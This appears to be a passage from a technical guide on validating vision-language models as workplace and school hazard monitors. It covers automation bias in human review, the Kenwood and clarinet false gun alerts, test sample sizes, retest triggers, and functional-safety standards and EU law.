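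Given the first result, a guard who can see the monitor's alerts may not be an independent check. If a monitor misses 10% of hazards and a guard watching alone would miss 3% of those, both miss 0.3% of all hazards. If the guard relies on the monitor and misses 41% of those same hazards, both miss 4.1% of all hazards, nearly 14 times as many.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into standard risk categories and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%.

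A written explanation can make over-trust worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the joint accuracy of person and model. This is a particular concern with VLMs because they can write a fluent reason for any alert.

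None of these experiments used alerts from a VLM, so the percentages can help in choosing which errors to test for but can't be used to predict how often they will occur. People did check a VLM's alerts in the mine trial described earlier, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often those people were wrong.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Two incidents at American schools show how human review can fail after software raises an alert, although both involved trained gun detectors rather than VLMs.

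The first happened on 20 October 2025 outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use software from Omnilert that searches footage from existing cameras for objects that resemble guns. According to The Baltimore Banner, Omnilert's staff checked an image of a student, decided it showed what looked like a gun and forwarded it to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

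| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The district's reviewers thus reached the right decision within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. According to the lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four teenagers, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon. Taki Allen, the 16-year-old in the image, had been eating crisps.

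The principal didn't notice the cancellation until after the police had cleared the grounds. According to a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, which The Baltimore Banner covered in November 2025, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, and also tried to contact safety staff. Somebody doing this on a phone could easily overlook the separate text that cancelled the alert.

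Under the district's rules, only the central safety office could validate or cancel an alert, and principals received it "for awareness". A principal could still set off a police response with one call. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight works only if the people responsible have enough control to prevent harm. The safety office could change the alert's status, but this did not affect what the other recipients did.

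Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

One of the extra recipients may recognise a real gun that the official reviewers dismiss. But if any recipient can start an armed response, adding recipients raises the false-response rate as well as lowering the miss rate, as adding an independent guard does.

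Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed. Its spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone.

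As Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*, the Inspector General's figures don't quite support the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police, but some of the others concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's monitoring process had already filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, so fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects needed the police.

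According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. Showing a principal such a high score is dangerous when fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needs the police. Reviewers should see how often past alerts with similar scores were real.

Retraining came soon afterwards, but the pressure to respond remained. In November 2025, a police supervisor in the same county requested a search of another school "out of an abundance of caution" after an Omnilert alert, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Officers found no threat. The article doesn't establish whether the reviewers had made a mistake or whether the supervisor would have requested the search anyway.

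### A confirmed clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, uses software from ZeroEyes, whose staff check every possible gun before sending an alert. The company hires reviewers with military or police experience, but on 9 December 2025 they made a wrong identification.

Published accounts give the order of events but not the time of each one. The software flagged a student in a corridor, and a ZeroEyes reviewer passed the image on as a suspected weapon. The school went into lockdown and police arrived within minutes. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. Dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look at the image suggested a band instrument. The officer found the student, who had a clarinet, hiding with others in the band room.

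News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) gives details from the police report that help explain the reviewer's mistake. The student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The clothes and posture that probably influenced the software also misled the reviewer, so their errors were far from independent. A reviewer who knew about the dress-up day might have decided differently, which is an argument for including somebody at the school in the review.

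ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that neither the company nor the school regards the alert as an error. He said that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that school officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended.

This defence is reasonable if a missed gun is vastly worse than a lockdown. But a reviewer who forwards every doubtful alert removes few false alarms, so the company can't also present human review as strong protection against them. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a person who is told that a computer has detected a gun, and that seconds matter, will tend to call the object a weapon. The experiments on how people respond to wrong advice support his argument.

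### Guns that the systems found and one they didn't

Both incidents are false alarms, but a fair judgment also has to count correct detections. ZeroEyes (2026) reports more than 1,000 verified gun detections since 2023. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a school district whose system identified six real firearms.

These numbers show that the detectors find guns. They can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many guns passed the cameras unnoticed, or precision, because they leave out false alerts. A buyer should ask the vendor for three totals over the same period: objects flagged by the software, alerts passed on by its reviewers, and confirmed guns.

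In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's software didn't detect the handgun before he fired. The Washington Post, citing CNN, says he was too far from the cameras. An injured student is suing the company, according to Matthews. A human reviewer couldn't have helped because the software gave them no alert to check. In this section's first calculation, such misses are the 10% of hazards that the monitor doesn't flag.

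### Why breast screening worked better

Human review of AI output can work well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists reading without AI. The share of missed cancers was therefore about a quarter lower with AI support (19.5% rather than 26.2%), with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12% less common, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

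The most important difference from the school systems is that radiologists saw every examination. The AI scored each one for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest risk. A radiologist could therefore catch a cancer that the AI had missed. At Antioch, by contrast, nobody reviewed the footage because the software raised no alert.

Conditions were also much easier than in live video. A mammogram is a standardized image, and the radiologist reading it doesn't have to decide within seconds. A false alarm leads to more tests, which can be distressing, but a false alarm from a surveillance camera can bring armed officers. Researchers can count many of the missed cancers because follow-up reveals them, whereas a hazard that a camera system misses often leaves no record unless somebody gets hurt.

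The trial also used an AI built for mammograms, not a general-purpose VLM. It is good evidence for dividing the work so that a trained person still examines the cases the AI labels safe, but weak evidence that a guard with a queue of video alerts will do equally well.

Sites can't have a person look carefully at every second of footage from every camera, but they can copy part of the design by giving reviewers a few random clips an hour from cameras that haven't raised an alert, like the random checks recommended earlier for measuring recall.

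### How many alerts a reviewer can handle

A reviewer who has too many alerts either rushes or falls behind. Suppose alerts arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and each takes $t$ seconds to check on average. The reviewer is busy for a share $\lambda t$ of the time. In the simplest queueing model, with check times that vary widely around the average, the mean time from alert to decision is

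$$W = \frac{t}{1 - \lambda t}$$

The table assumes an average check of 30 seconds.

| Alerts an hour | Share of time busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 33 s |
| 60 | 50% | 60 s |
| 96 | 80% | 150 s |
| 108 | 90% | 300 s |
| 120 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

Raising the load from 60 to 108 alerts an hour makes the wait five times as long. A site should therefore plan for reviewers to be busy about half the time. It should also sort the queue by urgency, so that an alert about a possible intruder doesn't wait behind ten alerts about badly stacked pallets.

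The lead time an alert needs includes the time spent on review. In the forklift aisle specified earlier, even the fastest review would delay the driver's buzzer too long, so it has to sound without review. A reviewer can still check the messages about extra riders and high loads, where a minute's delay does little harm.

### A first look without the monitor's opinion

To limit over-trust in the monitor, the software can show the reviewer the raw clip first, without a label, a confidence score or a box around the suspected object. The reviewer records "hazard", "no hazard" or "can't tell" before seeing the monitor's reason. If the reviewer's answer differs from the monitor's, the reviewer looks again, and the system keeps both answers.

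The first look still isn't fully independent, because the reviewer knows clips in the queue usually come from alerts. Mixing in the random clips from cameras that raised no alert helps with this too. The method takes a few more seconds per alert, and reviewers may miss a small object that a box would have marked, so a site should compare both versions on the same staged hazards.

A "can't tell" option matters for pictures like the one of the clarinet. Choosing it could trigger a second camera view or a call to someone nearby, which is less drastic than a lockdown and safer than dismissing the alert.

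### Planted test events

Since real hazards are rare, a site can't learn a reviewer's miss rate from ordinary work. It can insert recordings of staged hazards into the queue and count how many the reviewer confirms. If a reviewer misses 3 of 30, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. Combining results from several weeks gives a narrower range than using those from one shift.

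Planted events may also improve performance. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better standard for reporting targets when they became rare again. If one real alert in 500 needs a response, planting a hazard in every twentieth clip raises the share of reviewed clips that show a hazard from 0.2% to about 5%.

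The tests should include convincing false alarms as well, ideally with confident but wrong explanations, because otherwise a reviewer who confirms everything would get a perfect score. The software must also block planted events from reaching responders, because a staged gun that led to a real police call would create the danger the review is meant to prevent.

### Who can cancel a response

At Kenwood, the alert and its cancellation were sent separately, and the cancellation did not stop the response to the alert. The Inspector General later recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawsuit seeks to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations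 and training staff.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to the security team, which usually sends the principal a picture afterwards to ask who the student is. The district's safety director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. That claim is hard to assess without the number of alerts, but sending alerts only to the security team would have prevented the call that brought the police to Kenwood.

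For any alert that can lead to a forceful response, the following rules would close the gaps:

1. The alert goes first to a review desk with a named person in charge. If nobody decides within a set time, such as 60 seconds, it passes to a named deputy.
2. Other staff receive it only after the desk confirms it, unless the desk needs them to identify a person or an object.
3. A cancellation changes the alert itself, so that anyone who opens an old link or enlarges the picture sees "CANCELLED" across it.
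4. Whoever sends the responders checks the alert's current status before sending them, and passes any later cancellation on to them by radio.
5. Somebody who disagrees with a cancellation calls the desk. Somebody who sees a weapon directly calls the police without waiting for the desk.

The fourth rule matters most when the others fail. At Kenwood, the alert was cancelled 11 minutes before the principal called, and a single check by the precinct would have revealed this. A site can test the whole chain by issuing a staged alert, cancelling it and timing how long every recipient, including the police dispatcher, takes to learn of the cancellation.

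## Validating the monitor for a particular site

Good results on other footage are weak evidence that a monitor will work on a new camera. Wu and colleagues tested three commercial models on 862 events from their mine without training the models for that site (August 2026, model sizes unpublished). Recall was 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32% for Gemini 3 Flash and 25% for GPT-5.2. The scoring was strict, since an alert that named the wrong rule counted as a miss. Still, nobody could have predicted these figures from the models' general reputation.

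A site can test its own monitor in five stages. The early stages are cheap and put nobody at risk, and if the monitor fails one, the site doesn't need to run the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests on site footage | Whether the model copes with this camera, lighting and clothing | Live delays; hazards missing from the recordings |
| 2. Staged hazards | Missed and late warnings in chosen conditions | How often those conditions occur; hazards nobody thought to stage |
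| 3. Silent running beside existing safeguards | False alarms per shift, breakdowns, response times | How people react; a low miss rate, because real hazards are too few |
| 4. Limited use | Whether drivers and reviewers respond properly | Whether serious accidents become rarer |
| 5. Continued checking | Deterioration, and misses that the earlier stages didn't reveal | Performance after the next change |

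### From recordings to live use

For the offline stage, a site could copy the method in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026). The team asked three models to list the road users and traffic lights visible in 1,000 street photographs, using a fixed vocabulary. Software then compared each list with labels made by people. This method always gives the same answer the same score, whereas a second VLM acting as judge could make its own errors.

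The photographs all came from daytime drives in Boston, so a model that passed would still need a separate test at night. The two annotators agreed on every label, but each was checking labels the other had already made, and agreeing with a label is easier than producing the same one independently.

A site should choose the prompt using recordings from some days and test it on recordings from other days, because morning and afternoon clips from the same day show the same people, trucks and pallets.

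Staged hazards come next. The recall they give depends on which conditions the tester chose, so the site has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs. If a share $w_i$ of real hazards occurs in condition $i$, where the monitor's recall is $R_i$, then its overall recall is

$$R = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

Suppose the monitor catches every staged approach in full view, 79% of those with the person half hidden, and 38% of those at the far end at night. If these conditions account for 70%, 20% and 10% of real hazards, overall recall is about 90%. If they account for 40%, 40% and 20%, it is 79%. The site can estimate these shares from incident reports and recordings of near misses.

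During silent running, the monitor works live but the buzzer stays off, and every existing safeguard remains in place. The limit for the forklift aisle is four false alarms a shift. Forty false alarms in ten shifts would not show that the monitor meets this limit, because its long-run rate could still be above four. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor can raise at most 29 false alarms in ten shifts. Silent running also shows how often the monitor stops working. If it is down 2% of the time and catches 90% of hazards when it works, it catches about 88% overall.

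Limited use is the first stage in which the monitor affects anybody's behaviour. Farooq and colleagues list such closed-loop tests as future work for their robot monitor, so their published error rates don't include any effect of the warnings on the robot's movements. In the aisle, drivers may stop slowing down beside the racks once they expect a warning, which could make the aisle more dangerous even if the monitor works as specified. To check for this, the site could switch on the buzzer for one shift and compare the trucks' speeds with those recorded during silent running.

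### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of hazards, and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all of $n$ hazards is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples the exact formula is better. In the mine trial the monitor correctly identified all 12 missing helmets, but by that formula its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 22%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels, in which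 the 3 becomes about 4.6 at 99%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed, no misses | Hazards needed, one miss | Time for the no-miss test at two real hazards a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 15 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 30 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 2.9 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 29 years |

Using real hazards to show that the monitor misses at most 1% of them would therefore take nearly three years. By then the site would probably have replaced the model, so the result would apply to a monitor no longer in use. Staging 300 approaches instead, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours.

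A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. A monitor that misses 0.5% of hazards, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. Rejection becomes more likely when a monitor has to pass in several conditions. The plan for the aisle has seven, from a near approach in daylight to a half-hidden person at the far end at night. If each condition requires 29 approaches without a miss, a monitor that misses only 1% in each has a 13% chance of passing all seven. Allowing two misses in 61 approaches per condition rules out the same 10% miss rate and raises this monitor's chance of passing to about 85%. The larger test takes 427 approaches, or about 36 hours of work. The site has to fix the number of approaches in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good will eventually pass a bad monitor.

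Several clips of one event don't count as several hazards. If the tester cuts $n$ clips from events that supply $m$ clips each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on clips from the same event, the clips provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten near misses cut into 30 clips each make 300 clips. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 11. Catching every clip would then show a miss rate below about 24%, not below 1%.

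The rule of three also applies to subgroups (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). If only 30 of 300 hazards happened at night and the monitor caught them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its night-time miss rate is about 10%.

Some hazards, such as a loaded truck tipping over, are too dangerous to stage. The tester can simulate them, but the monitor may react to something artificial in the images. To check for this, the tester can recreate 30 of the staged approaches in the simulator. If the monitor catches 28 of the staged approaches but only 15 of the simulated versions, its simulated results don't reliably predict its performance in the aisle. Whether hazards are staged or simulated, the tester still needs the matched safe scenes to detect a monitor that always raises an alert.

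### Finding misses when no alert sounded

A report that a monitor missed no hazards means little unless somebody looked for missed hazards. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered, and for how long. The same questions apply to the hours when a monitor raises no alerts.

Suppose the aisle's camera records 20,000 encounters between people and moving trucks in 100 shifts. The monitor raises an alert in 60 of them, and reviewers confirm 20 as real hazards. An auditor then watches 1,000 of the 19,940 silent encounters, chosen at random, which takes about four hours. The auditor finds one hazard, so the best estimate of the total number missed is

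$$19{,}940 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 20$$

The monitor would have caught 20 of 40 hazards, a recall of 50%. But with only one missed hazard found in the audit, the total number of misses could be anywhere from one to about 110, so recall could be nearly 100% or as low as 15%. Even if the audit had found none, there could have been up to 60 misses. Random audits are therefore a poor way to show that a monitor misses few hazards, though they are good for discovering that it misses many.

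An independent sensor can direct the auditor to footage likely to show missed hazards. Suppose distance sensors on the trucks recorded 300 encounters closer than 3 m in which the monitor raised no alert. The auditor can watch all 300. If eight turn out to be hazards, adding them to the 20 that the monitor caught gives a recall of at most 20 of 28, or 71%. The auditor may also overlook some hazards, so the site mixes 20 recordings of staged hazards into the 300. If the auditor finds 16 of the staged hazards, or 80%, then finding eight real ones suggests that the monitor missed ten, for a recall of 67%. The random sample is still useful for finding hazards that the distance sensors also missed.

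People who watch the same cameras can serve as the independent sensor. In the mine trial, the monitor missed 22% of the 32 violations that inspectors found, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be between 9% and 40%.

Incident reports are the fourth source. Each gives a time and place, so evaluators can check whether the monitor raised an alert. Workers don't report most near misses, so the reports can't be used to estimate the monitor's miss rate, but they may reveal a kind of hazard that nobody thought to stage.

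### What has to trigger a retest

A validation result applies to one combination of camera, scene, prompt and model. Even a change that looks harmless, such as new work clothing, may affect detection. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothes meant to make pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. In tests on three cars, two did not slow for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. The American motoring association AAA found mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. These systems use trained detectors, and there seems to be no equivalent test of a VLM. A warehouse that issues new vests should still repeat its staged approaches with a dummy wearing one.

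| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Camera moved, replaced or refocused | Visibility check at every distance; staged approaches in all conditions |
| Dirt or water on the lens | Cleaning, comparison with a reference picture, one staged approach |
| New season or lighting | Approaches in low sun and at night; a week of false-alarm counts |
| New clothing, trucks or racks | Staged approaches and matched safe scenes with the new items |
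| Revised prompt, threshold or frame rate | All saved clips, then new staged approaches |
| Model updated, compressed or moved to other hardware | All five stages, with a shorter silent run if the first results match the old ones |

Some results should also trigger a retest, even when nothing is known to have changed. These include any missed hazard that could have killed somebody, a week in which false alarms exceed the limit, and a failed routine check.

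A provider may update a hosted model without the site's knowledge. To detect this, the site can run the same saved clips every week and count the answers that changed. Suppose the model caught 94 of 100 hazards last week and 84 this week, with 12 newly missed and two newly caught. If the model had not changed, each of the 14 differences would be equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, and 12 or more new misses would occur less than 1% of the time. The site should first run the unchanged model several times, since some models give different answers to the same clip.

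Further training also produces a new monitor. Wu and colleagues retrained theirs through four rounds of corrections from the mine, each with 500 newly checked samples, and then froze the final version before the four-month trial. If they had kept retraining during the trial, its results would have been an average over several monitors.

Saved clips bypass the camera, so they can't reveal a dirty lens or a frozen picture. That requires a live test, such as wheeling a dummy into view. If such faults occur $\lambda$ times a year and only the live test reveals them, a test every $T$ years leaves the monitor out of action for an average share of time of about

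$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault lasts half a test interval on average. With four faults a year, a monthly test leaves the monitor blind 17% of the time, and a daily test 0.5%.

### Advice or a safety function

These tests don't establish how much the site may rely on the monitor. An advisory monitor adds a warning to safeguards that are already sufficient, while a safety function is one that the site relies on in its risk assessment. The monitor is advisory only if the aisle would still be acceptably safe with it switched off. If the site raised the trucks' speed limit because the monitor was there, the aisle would not be, and the monitor is a safety function even if the manual calls it advisory.

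IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level has two sets of limits, one for functions that have to act at most once a year and one for functions that act more often or continuously. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces both sets.

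| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The aisle specification falls far short of SIL 1, although its allowance of one miss in ten looks close. The hourly limits apply because two hazards a week are about 100 a year. Two hazards in 168 hours are 0.012 an hour, so a 10% miss rate gives 0.0012 dangerous failures an hour, about 120 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get below the limit, the monitor would have to miss fewer than 0.084% of hazards. Demonstrating this would take about 3,600 independent hazards without a miss, or 34 years' worth at two a week. Intertek adds that product standards, such as ISO 13849 for machinery, can require the hourly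 measure anyway.

Published miss rates are far from these limits, except where the test was easy or the monitor raised alerts constantly.

| Model and date | Hazards missed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, 2 billion, mine trial (Wu and colleagues, August 2026) | 22% | Counts only violations that inspectors found |
| Cosmos-Reason1, 7 billion, driving clips (Runwal and colleagues, 2026) | 23% | Flagged 47% of normal clips |
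| InternVL, 7–8 billion, robot recordings (Farooq and colleagues, November 2026) | 78% | Best result for a warning at a usable time |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, road pictures (Brusnicki and colleagues, 2025) | 9% | Training and test pictures from one collection; no timing |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion, excavator pictures (Zhou, November 2026) | 0% | Raised an alert on every picture |

The last row shows that these limits cover only dangerous failures. A monitor that never stops sounding its buzzer would satisfy them on paper.

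Even a very low miss rate would not by itself satisfy IEC 61508. The standard's numerical limits apply to random failures, such as a broken component. It treats software errors as systematic and requires a controlled development process to prevent them, which the owner of a hosted commercial model can't normally document. The SIL figures are therefore useful for judging how far a VLM falls short of a safety device, but much less useful as a target to reach through testing alone.

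### Standards for sensors, robots and vehicles

IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors, covers light curtains, laser scanners and some camera-based devices. It specifies how a device must behave when an internal fault occurs. It also requires detection to be verified with test pieces of a known size, but a VLM has no minimum object size that it is certain to detect.

Industrial robots have to meet ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which set requirements for force, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the tension between flexible models and repeatable, certified behaviour as a core barrier to using these models in factories. A builder can avoid much of this tension by leaving the certified stop unchanged and allowing the VLM only to request a slower speed.

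For vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed processor, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. Most VLM errors fall under ISO 21448, since a VLM that mistakes a child for a signpost is working as built. That standard directs manufacturers to look for the conditions that cause such errors and to reduce the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and the evidence for their safety. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a universal miss rate, so manufacturers have to justify their own. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 give too little concrete guidance for driving features that use VLMs.

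### European law and its dates

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to remove a hazard if they can, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings about the remaining risk. In the aisle, a barrier between people and trucks therefore takes priority over a buzzer.

The Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products with the highest risk. These need third-party assessment, according to a European Parliament summary. It is uncertain whether the phrase covers a VLM that no longer learns after training. Intertek (2025), which as a testing company earns money from assessments, interprets it broadly enough to include frozen, pre-trained networks. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, a working group on the official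 guide to the Regulation is dealing with AI safety functions.

Several of the technical requirements affect how a builder can use a VLM as a safety function:

- The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and record any change to it.
- It must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years.
- For self-evolving systems, it must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year.
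- Operators may not change settings or rules if this could create a hazard.

The first two requirements would be hard to meet with a hosted model that its provider can replace overnight. A supervisor could violate the last one by editing the prompt to make the buzzer sound less often.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed them in July. The current dates are as follows.

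| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; deadline for equivalent rules in the Machinery Regulation |

The December 2027 date may apply to purely advisory monitors too. A system that records which driver broke a rule, so that a manager can evaluate the driver, could be high-risk even if it isn't connected to a machine. Systems on the market before that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the site's change log also matters legally.

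For products, the amended Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Functions that only assist the user or add convenience don't count as safety functions. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly explains that the aim is to avoid covering every AI feature in a machine. The supervisor's list of badly stacked loads is probably outside the definition. A buzzer built into a truck is probably inside it, because its purpose is to prevent injury, even though the driver does the braking. If a site itself connects the monitor to a truck's brakes, the change may count as a substantial modification and give the site a manufacturer's legal duties.

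The 2026 change moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly, and the European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cites vision systems that detect people as an example of the devices affected by the change.

Two European trade unionists, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. In their example, a forklift's AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and no record explains why. They fear that workers will lack protection until August 2028 and that the new rules will be weaker. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* implies that the protection has only moved.

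The unions' case on timing is weaker than it sounds, because the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products also start only in August 2028. The move therefore adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation will also require some records from January 2027. The unions' worry about the content is reasonable, because nobody can read the requirements yet. Technical standards are late as well. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management.

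### Acceptance checklist for the forklift aisle

The monitor in this example remains advisory. If it fails under only one condition, the site can restrict its use or slow the trucks under that condition, then test again.

| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| Role | The risk assessment is acceptable with the monitor switched off; the distance sensor and brake have passed their own tests |
| Camera | People and trucks are clearly visible up to 26 m apart in daylight, at night and in low sun |
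| Record | Model version, prompt, threshold, frame rate and camera position are on file |
| Offline test | Footage comes from days that played no part in choosing the prompt or threshold |
| Staged approaches | At most two missed or late warnings in 61 approaches, in each of the seven conditions |
| Safe encounters | No alerts in 150 varied encounters, including matched safe scenes |
| Timing | Buzzer sounds at least 4 seconds before the truck breaks the safety distance |
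| Slower hazards | Extra riders and loads above 1.8 m pass their own tests, and messages reach the supervisor |
| Silent running | At most 29 false buzzers in ten new shifts |
| Audit | Somebody has watched every close encounter without an alert and 1,000 random ones, and has explained each miss |
| Breakdown | "Monitor off" light comes on when the tester covers the lens, freezes the picture or cuts the network |
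| Limited use | Four weeks on one shift, without faster driving or ignored buzzers |
| Routine checks | Live dummy test every day; saved clips every week; audit every three months |
| Authority | A named person can switch off the buzzer and must order a retest after any listed change |
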